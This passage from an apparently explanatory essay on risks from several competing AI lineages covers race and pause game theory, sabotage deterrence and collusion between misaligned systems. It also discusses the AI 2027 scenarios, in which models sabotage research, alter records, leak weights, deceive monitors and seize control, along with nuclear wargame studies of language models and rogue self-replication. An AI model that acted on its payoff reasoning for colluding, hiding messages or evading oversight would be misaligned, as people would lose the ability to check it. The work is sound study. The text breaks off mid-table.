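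A two-year lead would also mean that only other American lineages could check a misaligned American system, so the US government would have to keep several of them near the frontier.

### When both sides would pause

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because each country would be tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that a moratorium could still be in each country's own interest. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a winner that paused has none. Losing control is a catastrophe for both countries.

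A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. When *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the leader prefers to pause alongside a paused laggard if

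*C* > 5.18 × (1 − *P*) − 1

For the laggard, *P* replaces 1 − *P*. The formulas give these results for two sizes of lead:

| | No lead (Δ = 0) | A lead of Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 88% |
| Leader pauses if the laggard does and *C* is above | 1.6 | 0 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader does and *C* is above | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, so *C* is 3. If the countries are level, each is willing to pause as long as the other does, although they may both race if they don't trust each other. With a lead of 0.2, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard prefers to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

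A larger lead makes the leader more willing to slow down and the laggard less willing. This is a problem for the idea of using a lead to slow down, because the laggard may overtake the leader during the pause with a less safe system. However, a leader that has used up most of its lead is closer to being level with the laggard, and both countries might agree to stop when they are level.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that pausing makes superintelligence completely safe. Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years of human research would be enough, and if he is right, a country that pauses and then wins could still cause a catastrophe. The model also has only two players, who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists largely of polls, open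 letters and summits from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how large *C* is to the people who would decide.

Trust is also a smaller obstacle if each side can check on the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips and place them in data centres that both countries inspect. It estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That would give a deal time to work, but agreements often end within a decade. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted about two years after it took effect.

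### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain a leader without its consent. Countries would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that became too dangerous, first by hacking and then, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A country that is years behind in AI can still have missiles, so sabotage does not require a close rival lineage. Deciding in advance when to attack also shortens the decision step.

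The main objection is that a government would have to judge from outside when another country's project had become dangerous. AI improves gradually and developers keep their best work secret, so an attack might come too late or start a war over a system that was not dangerous. The threat of attack is also meant to deter governments and companies, not the AI. A misaligned system that expects an attack on its data centre has a reason to copy itself elsewhere sooner.

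The blogger thezvi observes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Plan A includes a milder form of the same threat. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or both might build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. But the two countries would have to agree to such an arrangement before either could use it.

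## A few lineages: collusion between misaligned systems

A close rival helps people contain a misaligned leader only if it sides with the people. If the rival is also misaligned, it may do better by joining the leader, and the two systems could take over together and share the gains. This would be *collusion*, which means cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the humans who rely on them to check each other.

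Suppose a bank has a Google model write its payment software and an OpenAI model review it, and a serious flaw gets through. The reviewer may have missed the flaw because it has the same blind spot as the writer, which would be a correlated error. In collusion, the reviewer notices the flaw but keeps quiet because it expects to benefit from the writer's success. The two models can collude without exchanging messages, each staying silent because it expects the other to do the same.

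Most cooperation between AI systems is harmless, as when two companies' agents arrange a delivery that both companies want. Collusion over prices does cause harm, but not through a loss of control. If several shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, customers lose money even though the programs are doing what their owners want.

### The argument for a joint takeover

For a few lineages to take over by colluding, four things have to be true:

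1. At least two of the leading systems are misaligned.
2. Each expects to gain more from a joint takeover than from exposing the other.
3. They can communicate, and they trust each other enough to act together.
4. No aligned system exposes them in time, or people ignore the one that does.

#### Several misaligned systems at once

If three lineages each have an independent 30% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two are misaligned is about 22%. In most of those cases the third lineage is aligned and could report the other two. The chance that all three are misaligned is about 3%. But if misalignment would come from a training method that all three developers use, both figures could be close to 30%, and when some lineages were misaligned there would rarely be an aligned one to report them.

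#### What each system gains

Let *p* be the chance that a joint takeover succeeds, *s* the system's share of the gains, and *e* what it would gain by exposing the plan. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the system prefers to collude when

*p* × *s* > *e*

With a 60% chance of success and a half share, colluding is worth 0.3, so the system colludes if exposing the plan is worth 0.2 but not if it is worth 0.4. If there is also a 40% chance that its partner exposes the plan first, the value of colluding falls to 0.18, and the system does better to expose the plan even at 0.2. A system may therefore betray its partner only because it fears being betrayed. Competition authorities use this fear against price cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

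A misaligned system has less reason to trust such an offer. Reporting its rival might win people's confidence and remove a competitor. But people might examine the reporting system next, and its developer could retrain or delete it despite any promises.

Systems with different goals can have reason to collude even if only one of them can end up in control. Suppose people will shut two systems down unless the systems cooperate. Each system values its own control of the world at 1, and values both the other's control and being shut down at 0. If the systems remove people and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss to being shut down. They would have no reason to cooperate if each valued the other's control at −1, since the coin toss would then be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down. Goals that are exact opposites like this are unlikely to arise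 by accident.

However, this argument also applies to alliances with people. Humans are one more party whose goals differ from a misaligned system's, and the system might do as well by joining them against the other AI. Anyone who expects AI systems to side with each other has to explain why they would make better partners for one another than people would.

#### Communication and trust

The usual explanation is that advanced systems could understand each other better than people can understand them. A system that can inspect another's workings, or simulate its reasoning, may be able to tell whether the other will keep a promise. People cannot yet do this reliably. If they could, they would have less need to set AI systems against each other, because they could check each system directly.

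The same ability might also help aligned systems recognise one another. They would have a shared aim, whereas misaligned systems may have only an obstacle in common. An alliance of misaligned systems could split as soon as it had won. That would be too late to help people, but the prospect of a split might stop the alliance from forming. It is also unclear how two systems would inspect each other in practice, since developers guard their models' weights closely.

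Communication is easier to test. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) examined whether language models could pass hidden information in text that looked innocent to an observer. The models tested, which are now far out of date, had limited ability to do this, though GPT-4 was markedly better than the others. The experiments also measured only ability, and a model that can hide a message may not be inclined to.

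The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in breaking rules, but nearly all were copies of one model. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a Claude model and a GPT model would trust each other.

#### Whether anyone listens

An aligned system's report of a plot also helps only if people believe it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people do not act on such a report. Agent-3, a model built by a fictional American company called OpenBrain, monitors its more capable successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes Agent-4 better at some alignment research, as if it had been putting effort into sabotage. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often.

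OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4. But each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, and the Chinese developer DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. In this story, a close rival makes people less willing to act on a warning. Agent-3 is also misaligned, though it isn't plotting against anyone, so a monitor doesn't have to be fully aligned to give a useful warning.

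### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI safety researchers have been too quick to assume that highly capable systems will collude. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion depends on conditions that people can control.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
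| Effect of one defector | The plot can survive | The plot fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few controlled channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) applies these conditions to large projects by splitting the work into separate jobs. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans with advice from other AI systems, which compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and schedules, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

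Drexler points out that people have ordinary reasons to work this way. Several proposals are usually better than one, and critics improve them. A model that treats each question as new gives more consistent answers, and it cannot build an understanding with another model over many rounds. None of the systems has to be trustworthy by itself, as long as each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

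Adding reviewers can help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose each has a 30% chance of reporting a deceptive plan. The chance that nobody reports it is 34% with three reviewers and less than 0.1% with 20. But 20 copies of one model may all make the same decision, in which case the chance that nobody reports the plan is 70%, the same as with one reviewer. Drexler accepts that people should sometimes treat a set of copies as a single source of information.

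#### Replies to Drexler

Sceptics reply that if 20 systems much cleverer than people can all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way. A designer who arranges the incentives so that betrayal looks like the best choice may have overlooked an option that the systems notice. On this view, Drexler's conditions could prevent collusion among modestly capable systems but fail for the highly capable ones, which matter most.

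There are also practical objections. Developers earn money by letting agents use the internet, remember earlier work and deal with other agents, all of which make communication hard to control. Leading models learn from much of the same text, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of each other. One large model may do a job better than a collection of specialised ones. A system that is good at catching deception also has to reason well about deception, a skill its developer might prefer it not to have.

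Drexler replies to such examples that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and he is right that one failed arrangement does not refute this. He also argues that people who assume collusion is inevitable may neglect methods that would make them safer. But developers need an arrangement that they can identify in advance and would use while competing with each other, and a safe arrangement could exist without meeting those conditions.

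Dictators who fear a coup by their own soldiers face a similar problem, so they often set up several security agencies that watch one another. Even if everyone in these agencies hates the dictator, nobody wants to be the first to suggest a coup, because a colleague might report it. This often works for years. But it tends to make the armed forces less effective, so a government or company in a race might be tempted to skip the equivalent precautions with AI. More members also don't always make a plot harder. Dictators often keep their inner circle small, because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough allies.

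A world with a few lineages meets few of Drexler's conditions by default. It has only a handful of leading systems, their developers use similar methods, and their agents can meet repeatedly on the internet. Having three companies instead of one provides some of the diversity he wants, but someone still has to give the models separate jobs, limit how they communicate, and act on what they report. One can agree with him about a large, carefully designed group of systems and still expect two very capable systems to collude if left to deal with each other freely.

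### Rivals that conquered without colluding

People might also lose control if the AI systems fail to cooperate. The Spanish conquest of the Americas is again a common comparison, this time because the conquerors fought each other during it. In 1520, Hernán Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital to face a second Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited most of its survivors. The Spaniards' local allies may have outnumbered them by 100 to 1.

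In the AI version, the United States and China each have a misaligned system. Each system tells the people around it that the other is worse. Many of these people suspect that their own system is misaligned too, but they obey it because they are more afraid of the foreign one. The two systems use the two countries to fight each other until one system or alliance wins, and people hand over more control in the meantime. Some people might call for humanity to unite against both systems, as some in Mexico called for everyone there to unite against the Spaniards, but they might be too few or too late.

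The comparison is useful because it depends only on people fearing each other's AI more than their own, not on the systems trusting each other. But the Spaniards arrived from outside with technology their opponents had never seen, whereas AI systems will develop inside societies that build them, study them and supply their electricity. Defenders of the comparison cite the British conquest of India, which followed more than a century of trade, so surprise may not be essential.

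The comparison also leaves out what people can gain when their opponents fight each other. While Cortés was away dealing with the second force, the men he had left behind provoked an uprising, and soon after his return the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city. He needed another year and a large army of local allies to take it. A war between two AI systems might give people a similar opening to shut both down. Unlike the Aztecs, people would also have AI tools of their own, including older models and perhaps an aligned lineage.

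Finally, the conquerors were all Spaniards who served the same king, and those who lost a quarrel among themselves could change sides and still share in the conquest. A misaligned system that loses to another might get nothing, so it has more reason to seek help from people before it loses.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 and the race continues. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain still uses earlier models to monitor Agent-5, but two of them are too weak to understand it and the third is Agent-4. By 2028, Agent-5 is advising most senior people in the American government.

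DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese system, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each then warns its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries put their AI in charge of more of their armed forces and build vast numbers of robots and factories under AI management.

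The two systems would look like enemies to an outside observer throughout this period, even though the arms race benefits both. Visible rivalry between lineages is therefore weak evidence against collusion.

In 2029 the two systems propose a peace agreement under which both countries will replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to care about the success of both nations, but it actually carries out a compromise between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Consensus-1 has no rival, and it waits until its position is secure. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone, so a scenario that began with several competing developers ends with one system in control.

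#### How the systems enforce the deal

The gradual replacement is meant to deter either system from breaking the agreement, because cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. If one side changed its mind when 30% of its computing infrastructure already ran Consensus-1, it would have to use the remaining 70% to fight that 30% and all of the other side's infrastructure. Either side could hide some data centres, but once Consensus-1 runs most of a country's computers, it will search for them.

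This depends on both sides being able to check that Consensus-1 represents the compromise. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that they could. Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 might not notice if Agent-5 built the successor to serve Agent-5 alone. To accept that risk, DeepCent-2 might demand more than Agent-5 would be willing to give.

The two systems would also have to extract their own values accurately, combine them and put the result into a new system. Gatlen gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its own values with over 99% accuracy, even before combining them with another system's. All of Gatlen's probabilities are intuitive guesses, so the decimal places mean little. But the objection is serious, because this kind of collusion would require the systems to have solved much of the alignment problem that their developers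 failed to solve.

Agent-5 might still have reason to make a deal despite its superiority, because DeepCent-2 could persuade China to bomb American data centres or convince the world to shut both systems down. Gatlen puts the chance that DeepCent-2 has enough leverage of this kind at about 70%, if making the deal itself has no drawbacks.

Gatlen also suggests a simpler contract. Suppose open conflict has a 50% chance of destroying both systems, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of control and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, with the loser deleted. Each would double its chance of winning, and neither would have to merge its values with the other's. But the loser would have to accept deletion, and there is no stronger third party to force it to. If such problems prevent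 a deal, the systems may fight even though both would prefer to cooperate.

#### A version with an aligned rival

In *AI 2027*, no aligned system is powerful enough to interfere. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes this by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. One of them, Elaris Labs, develops a mostly aligned model called Elara-3.

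The American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal its weights. China's leading system, Deep-1, examines the stolen copy and agrees to work with it. The two systems place copies of both models throughout the Chinese developer's work, so that neither can easily seize power without the other and both have a reason to keep cooperating whether or not they trust each other.

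Deep-1 is a retrained version of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model that China had also stolen, so the two colluding systems share a lineage even though they work in rival countries. The colluding systems in *AI 2027* may also share a lineage, because DeepCent retrains a stolen copy of Agent-2 before it has to develop its own models. Neither story is a clear example of collusion between independent lineages, which would probably be harder.

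Agent-4 and the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, later estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over by force, and that the chance will fall as Elara-3 improves. They instead offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes with Earth and to divide the rest of the universe, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. For systems that value resources in proportion to quantity, their combined three-quarters of space is worth far more than a 10% chance of all of it.

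Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the offer because the main alternative is a war that could kill huge numbers of people. Humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The AI Futures Project notes that the agreement could also have collapsed into a world war. The scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and the result depends on that optimism. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, it could have accepted the offer without telling anyone.

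## A few lineages: conflict between systems

Two AI systems that fail to reach a bargain may fight, and the fighting could kill large numbers of people even if neither system was hostile to them. If one system brought down the power grid to disable the other's data centres, it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps on the same grid. In a war lasting years, each side might also take over land, factories and electricity that people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call humanity a possible "civilian casualty" of AI conflict. They still prefer several superintelligences to one, but they accept that persistent conflict could reverse that judgement.

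The systems could be fighting for themselves or for the states or companies that control them. If they are misaligned, no government can end the war by ordering its side to stop. If they obey their controllers, people can still negotiate a ceasefire, but making the systems more obedient would not have prevented the war. Such a war is not a misalignment catastrophe, however destructive, because each system does what its controllers want. It could become one if a system escalates much further than its controllers intended.

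Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish conflict from collusion and from miscoordination, in which systems have the same goals but still get in each other's way. In conflict, the systems' goals differ, and they fail to reach an arrangement that would have suited them all better. Hammond and colleagues think several factors make such failures more likely, including unequal information, a lack of trustworthy commitments, and destabilising dynamics, such as two systems reacting to each other so fast that a small incident grows.

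### Why systems would fight at a loss

War destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements.

Suppose systems A and B both want a resource worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 in the fighting. War is then worth 45 to A (0.6 × 100 − 15) and 25 to B. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is at least as good for both as fighting.

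Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A secretly has a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%, so that war is worth 70 to it. B believes the odds are even and expects 35 from a war, so it will let A have no more than 65. A could avoid the war by proving its strength, but announcing it wouldn't be enough, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

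AI systems might have better ways to prove such things. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* shows mathematically that agents can reach efficient outcomes if each can commit to reveal its secrets only to partners that keep to the agreement. For example, two systems might let a program they both trust inspect them and report only which one would win. But some secrets lose their value once revealed. If one system's advantage is a software weakness that the other doesn't know it has, the other will fix the weakness as soon as it finds out.

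Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both systems know that A's chance of winning is 60% today and will be 80% next year. War is worth 25 to B now but would be worth only 5 next year, when A could keep 95 and B would have to accept. A may promise B 30 next year, but nothing would make A keep the promise. B therefore does better to attack today, even though neither side has any secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war while states compete to build advanced AI.

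AI could make the commitment problem worse, because a system that improves itself quickly may shift the balance of power in weeks. It might also make the problem easier to solve, if systems can inspect each other's workings or build a joint successor, as the two misaligned systems do in *AI 2027*. These methods would help less for a system that serves a government, because its promises are only as reliable as those of the government, which can retrain or replace it.

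Fearon was less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes are impossible to divide. Control of the only superintelligence might be an example. But rivals usually have other things to trade, or they can draw lots, which leaves only the commitment problem of making the loser accept the result.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It draws on fields including international relations, game theory and machine learning to look for technical and political ways to keep powerful AI systems from fighting. One of its questions is when transparency between systems helps. A system that can read its rival's plans can check the rival's promises, but it may also discover that the rival will back down if threatened.

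### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose two systems, A and B, claim the same data centres, and each can stand firm or give way. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

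If A makes itself unable to give way, and B sees this, B has to choose between 1 and −10. B gives way, and A gets 5. B could have done the same to A, so each wants to commit first. If both commit before either learns that the other has, both get −10.

A system that cannot see whether its rival has committed to standing firm can still work out whether to do so itself. Let *q* be the chance that the rival has committed, and assume that it otherwise gives way. Standing firm is worth 5 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q*, and giving way is worth 3 × (1 − *q*) + *q*. Standing firm is better if *q* is below 2/13, or about 15%. A system that thinks it is early enough for *q* to be below that threshold therefore has a reason to commit at once, before it has learned much about its rival.

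In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) discusses agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent gives in to any threat, however outrageous, that its rival can no longer withdraw, if resisting would have worse consequences. Rivals can exploit this, so the agent has an incentive to make binding commitments early, when it still understands little. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that rebuild themselves to punish anyone who bullies them but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Each might then treat the other's punishment as more bullying.

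*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* replies that a superintelligence has more options than driving straight or swerving. For example, it could commit to rejecting unfair deals while leaving some room for its rival's idea of fairness. Another suggestion is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that two systems with conflicting commitments can both withdraw them. But every system would have to adopt the delay before the race began, and the systems might then race to exploit its rules. Kokotajlo hopes that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would avoid commitment races, but he does not think this is obvious.

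Similarity between lineages might help here. If two systems know they reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both giving way (a payoff of 3) is much better than both standing firm (−10).

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how current language models behave when they lead imaginary states or advise real ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games over 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do, then chose an action without seeing its opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

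At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because only one of the three all-out wars was chosen, by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents turned it into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that Payne nevertheless describes GPT as willing to go to all-out war.

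No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, when waiting could mean certain defeat.

The rules encouraged some of this escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won outright. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, objected in *AI goes nuclear* (2026) that the simulator seems to reward escalation strongly.

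In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models without giving them a victory to pursue. They asked for advice in 151 scenarios, varying which country was making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

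This looks far more restrained than Payne's results partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 1% chance of nuclear use, about 27% of games would include it. Payne's figure was 95%, so the rules and the pressure of a continuing crisis probably mattered too.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that relied on such a model might not know what advice it would get in a crisis, and its rivals would find that advice even harder to predict.

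Small changes in presentation can also affect how readily models escalate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models playing a game about Greenland escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

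#### Adding a third side

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to test what makes conflict more likely. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the others do nothing and worst by doing nothing while another attacks, but peace is better for everyone than a mutual attack. Two models from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

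| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know when the game will end | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

If two agents decide independently and have a 65% chance of war between them, adding a third that is no more aggressive raises the chance to about 79%. The rise from 65% to 81.3% therefore does not show that the agents became more aggressive. The agents' written reasoning did turn more towards pre-emption and vulnerability, which suggests that the third agent had some further effect. Messages reduced the number of wars even though nothing forced the agents to keep their word.

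The same model played every side in each of Chupilkin's games, so most of the wars were between copies from one lineage. In Payne's one game between two copies of Claude, nuclear weapons were first used on the fourth turn. Copies that cooperate when they share a task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, may fight when people give them opposing roles.

#### What play in a game can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would act in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training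 data.

Data about language models helps predict how AI systems would behave, but a model may behave differently when it knows that nobody can get hurt. Touchent found that several of nine models, most of all Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would take part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model can also mistake the real world for a game, as the Claude models did in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed.

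Few of these studies compare the models with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models four crisis exercises that students at American universities had done. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Models and students both took more severe actions as the exercises went on, so some escalation is normal in such exercises. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became harsher.

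None of these experiments involved systems with hidden goals of their own. The experiments are better evidence about AI that advises or represents a state than about a war between misaligned superintelligences.

### Whether conflict needs rivals of similar strength

In Fearon's account, peace depends on whether the two sides agree about the odds and expect them to last, not on how evenly matched they are. Two systems can reach a deal whether their strengths are equal or unequal. If A had a 95% chance of winning in the earlier example, B would expect to lose 10 by fighting and would accept any share at all.

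A long lead makes it easier for two systems to agree about their odds of winning a war. When they are only weeks apart, each may think it is ahead. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. But uncertainty can make them cautious instead. If each believes it has only a 40% chance, each expects 25, and they can easily reach a deal. In the lag-attack-defence model, a system that is unsure whether it leads also has more reason to defend itself.

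A stronger system also deters its rivals only if they expect it to use its strength. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force but lost all four games against other models, which had learned that it would hold back. Four games are too few to prove much, but the results fit Fearon's point that resolve matters as well as capability.

A clear lead is less reassuring when it is growing, because the weaker side may attack while it still can, using missiles if its AI is not good enough. In all of Payne's games about a rising power, the models argued for acting before an opportunity closed. The scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the games show that the models can follow the argument for a preventive war, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

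The lead in AI changed hands often in 2026, which may be safer than it looks. A country that expects its developers to regain the lead within two months has little reason to start a war over losing it. It has much more reason if it expects a rival's lead to become permanent, for example because the rival's models have begun to do most of their own research. Several closely matched lineages could therefore coexist peacefully for years and still fight when one was about to gain a permanent lead.

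## Diffuse capability: populations of rogue systems

When a developer's own system colludes or fights, the developer still has the computers it runs on, and can search them for rogue deployments and try to switch the system off. A *rogue population* is harder to stop because its copies obtain their own computing power and run outside any human's control, and nobody can search every computer in the world to find them.

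The likelihood of a rogue population depends more on who holds the weights of capable models than on how many developers train them. A criminal has no model to launch if ten developers all keep their weights secure, but thousands of people have one if a single developer publishes a capable model. A thief who sells a closed model's weights has much the same effect, so a rogue population could appear even in a world with a single lineage.

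Published weights are also hard to make safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that people can cheaply retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, and can switch off any extra monitoring. If someone finds a new weakness in the model, the developer can't fix the copies other people already have.

A model's size also limits where it can run. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Models that large need a data centre, while a model with a few billion parameters can run on far more machines, many of them badly secured.

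### What a rogue population needs

In 2024 METR described the threat as a sequence of conditions. Somebody releases or steals the weights of a capable model. Copies then earn money, honestly or through crime, and spend it on computing power. They start new copies faster than they lose old ones, and enough of them survive attempts to shut them down.

A case from 2026 came close to meeting some of these conditions. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service, and captured the full instructions of a criminal AI agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent searched the internet for AI models that others had left exposed and used them to plan its attacks. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It could steal passwords, install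 software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfect the systems it had broken into.

In TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec says the agent was apparently designed to sustain itself, since each break-in could pay for the next. But the honeypot did not run the agent's tools, and Symantec did not report how many victims the agent had.

This case shows that an agent can combine two of METR's conditions by stealing computing power instead of earning money to buy it. It isn't evidence that a rogue population exists, because the agent was a criminal tool with a goal that people had chosen. The agent is a partial exception to the point about weights, because an agent that uses other people's models doesn't need its own copy. But a company that sells access to a closed model can block a stolen account, and it can't stop an agent that has its own copy of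 the weights this way.

METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. The case for this is that a model able to meet every condition could probably do more damage from inside its developer, where it would already have more computing power than escaped copies could easily buy and might be able to tamper with its successor's training. And to cause a catastrophe, a population that supports itself would need some further ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or disabling power grids on a large scale.

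### Growth and shutdown

Whether a rogue population grows depends on two rates. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy funds in a month, and *k* the share of copies that people shut down in a month. A population that starts with *N* copies then has, after *t* months,

*N* × (1 + *b* − *k*)^*t*

copies. It grows if *b* is larger than *k* and shrinks if *k* is larger. The table starts with 1,000 copies and sets *b* at 0.30, so every ten copies fund three new ones a month. These numbers are only illustrative.

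| Share shut down each month | Monthly change | Copies after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
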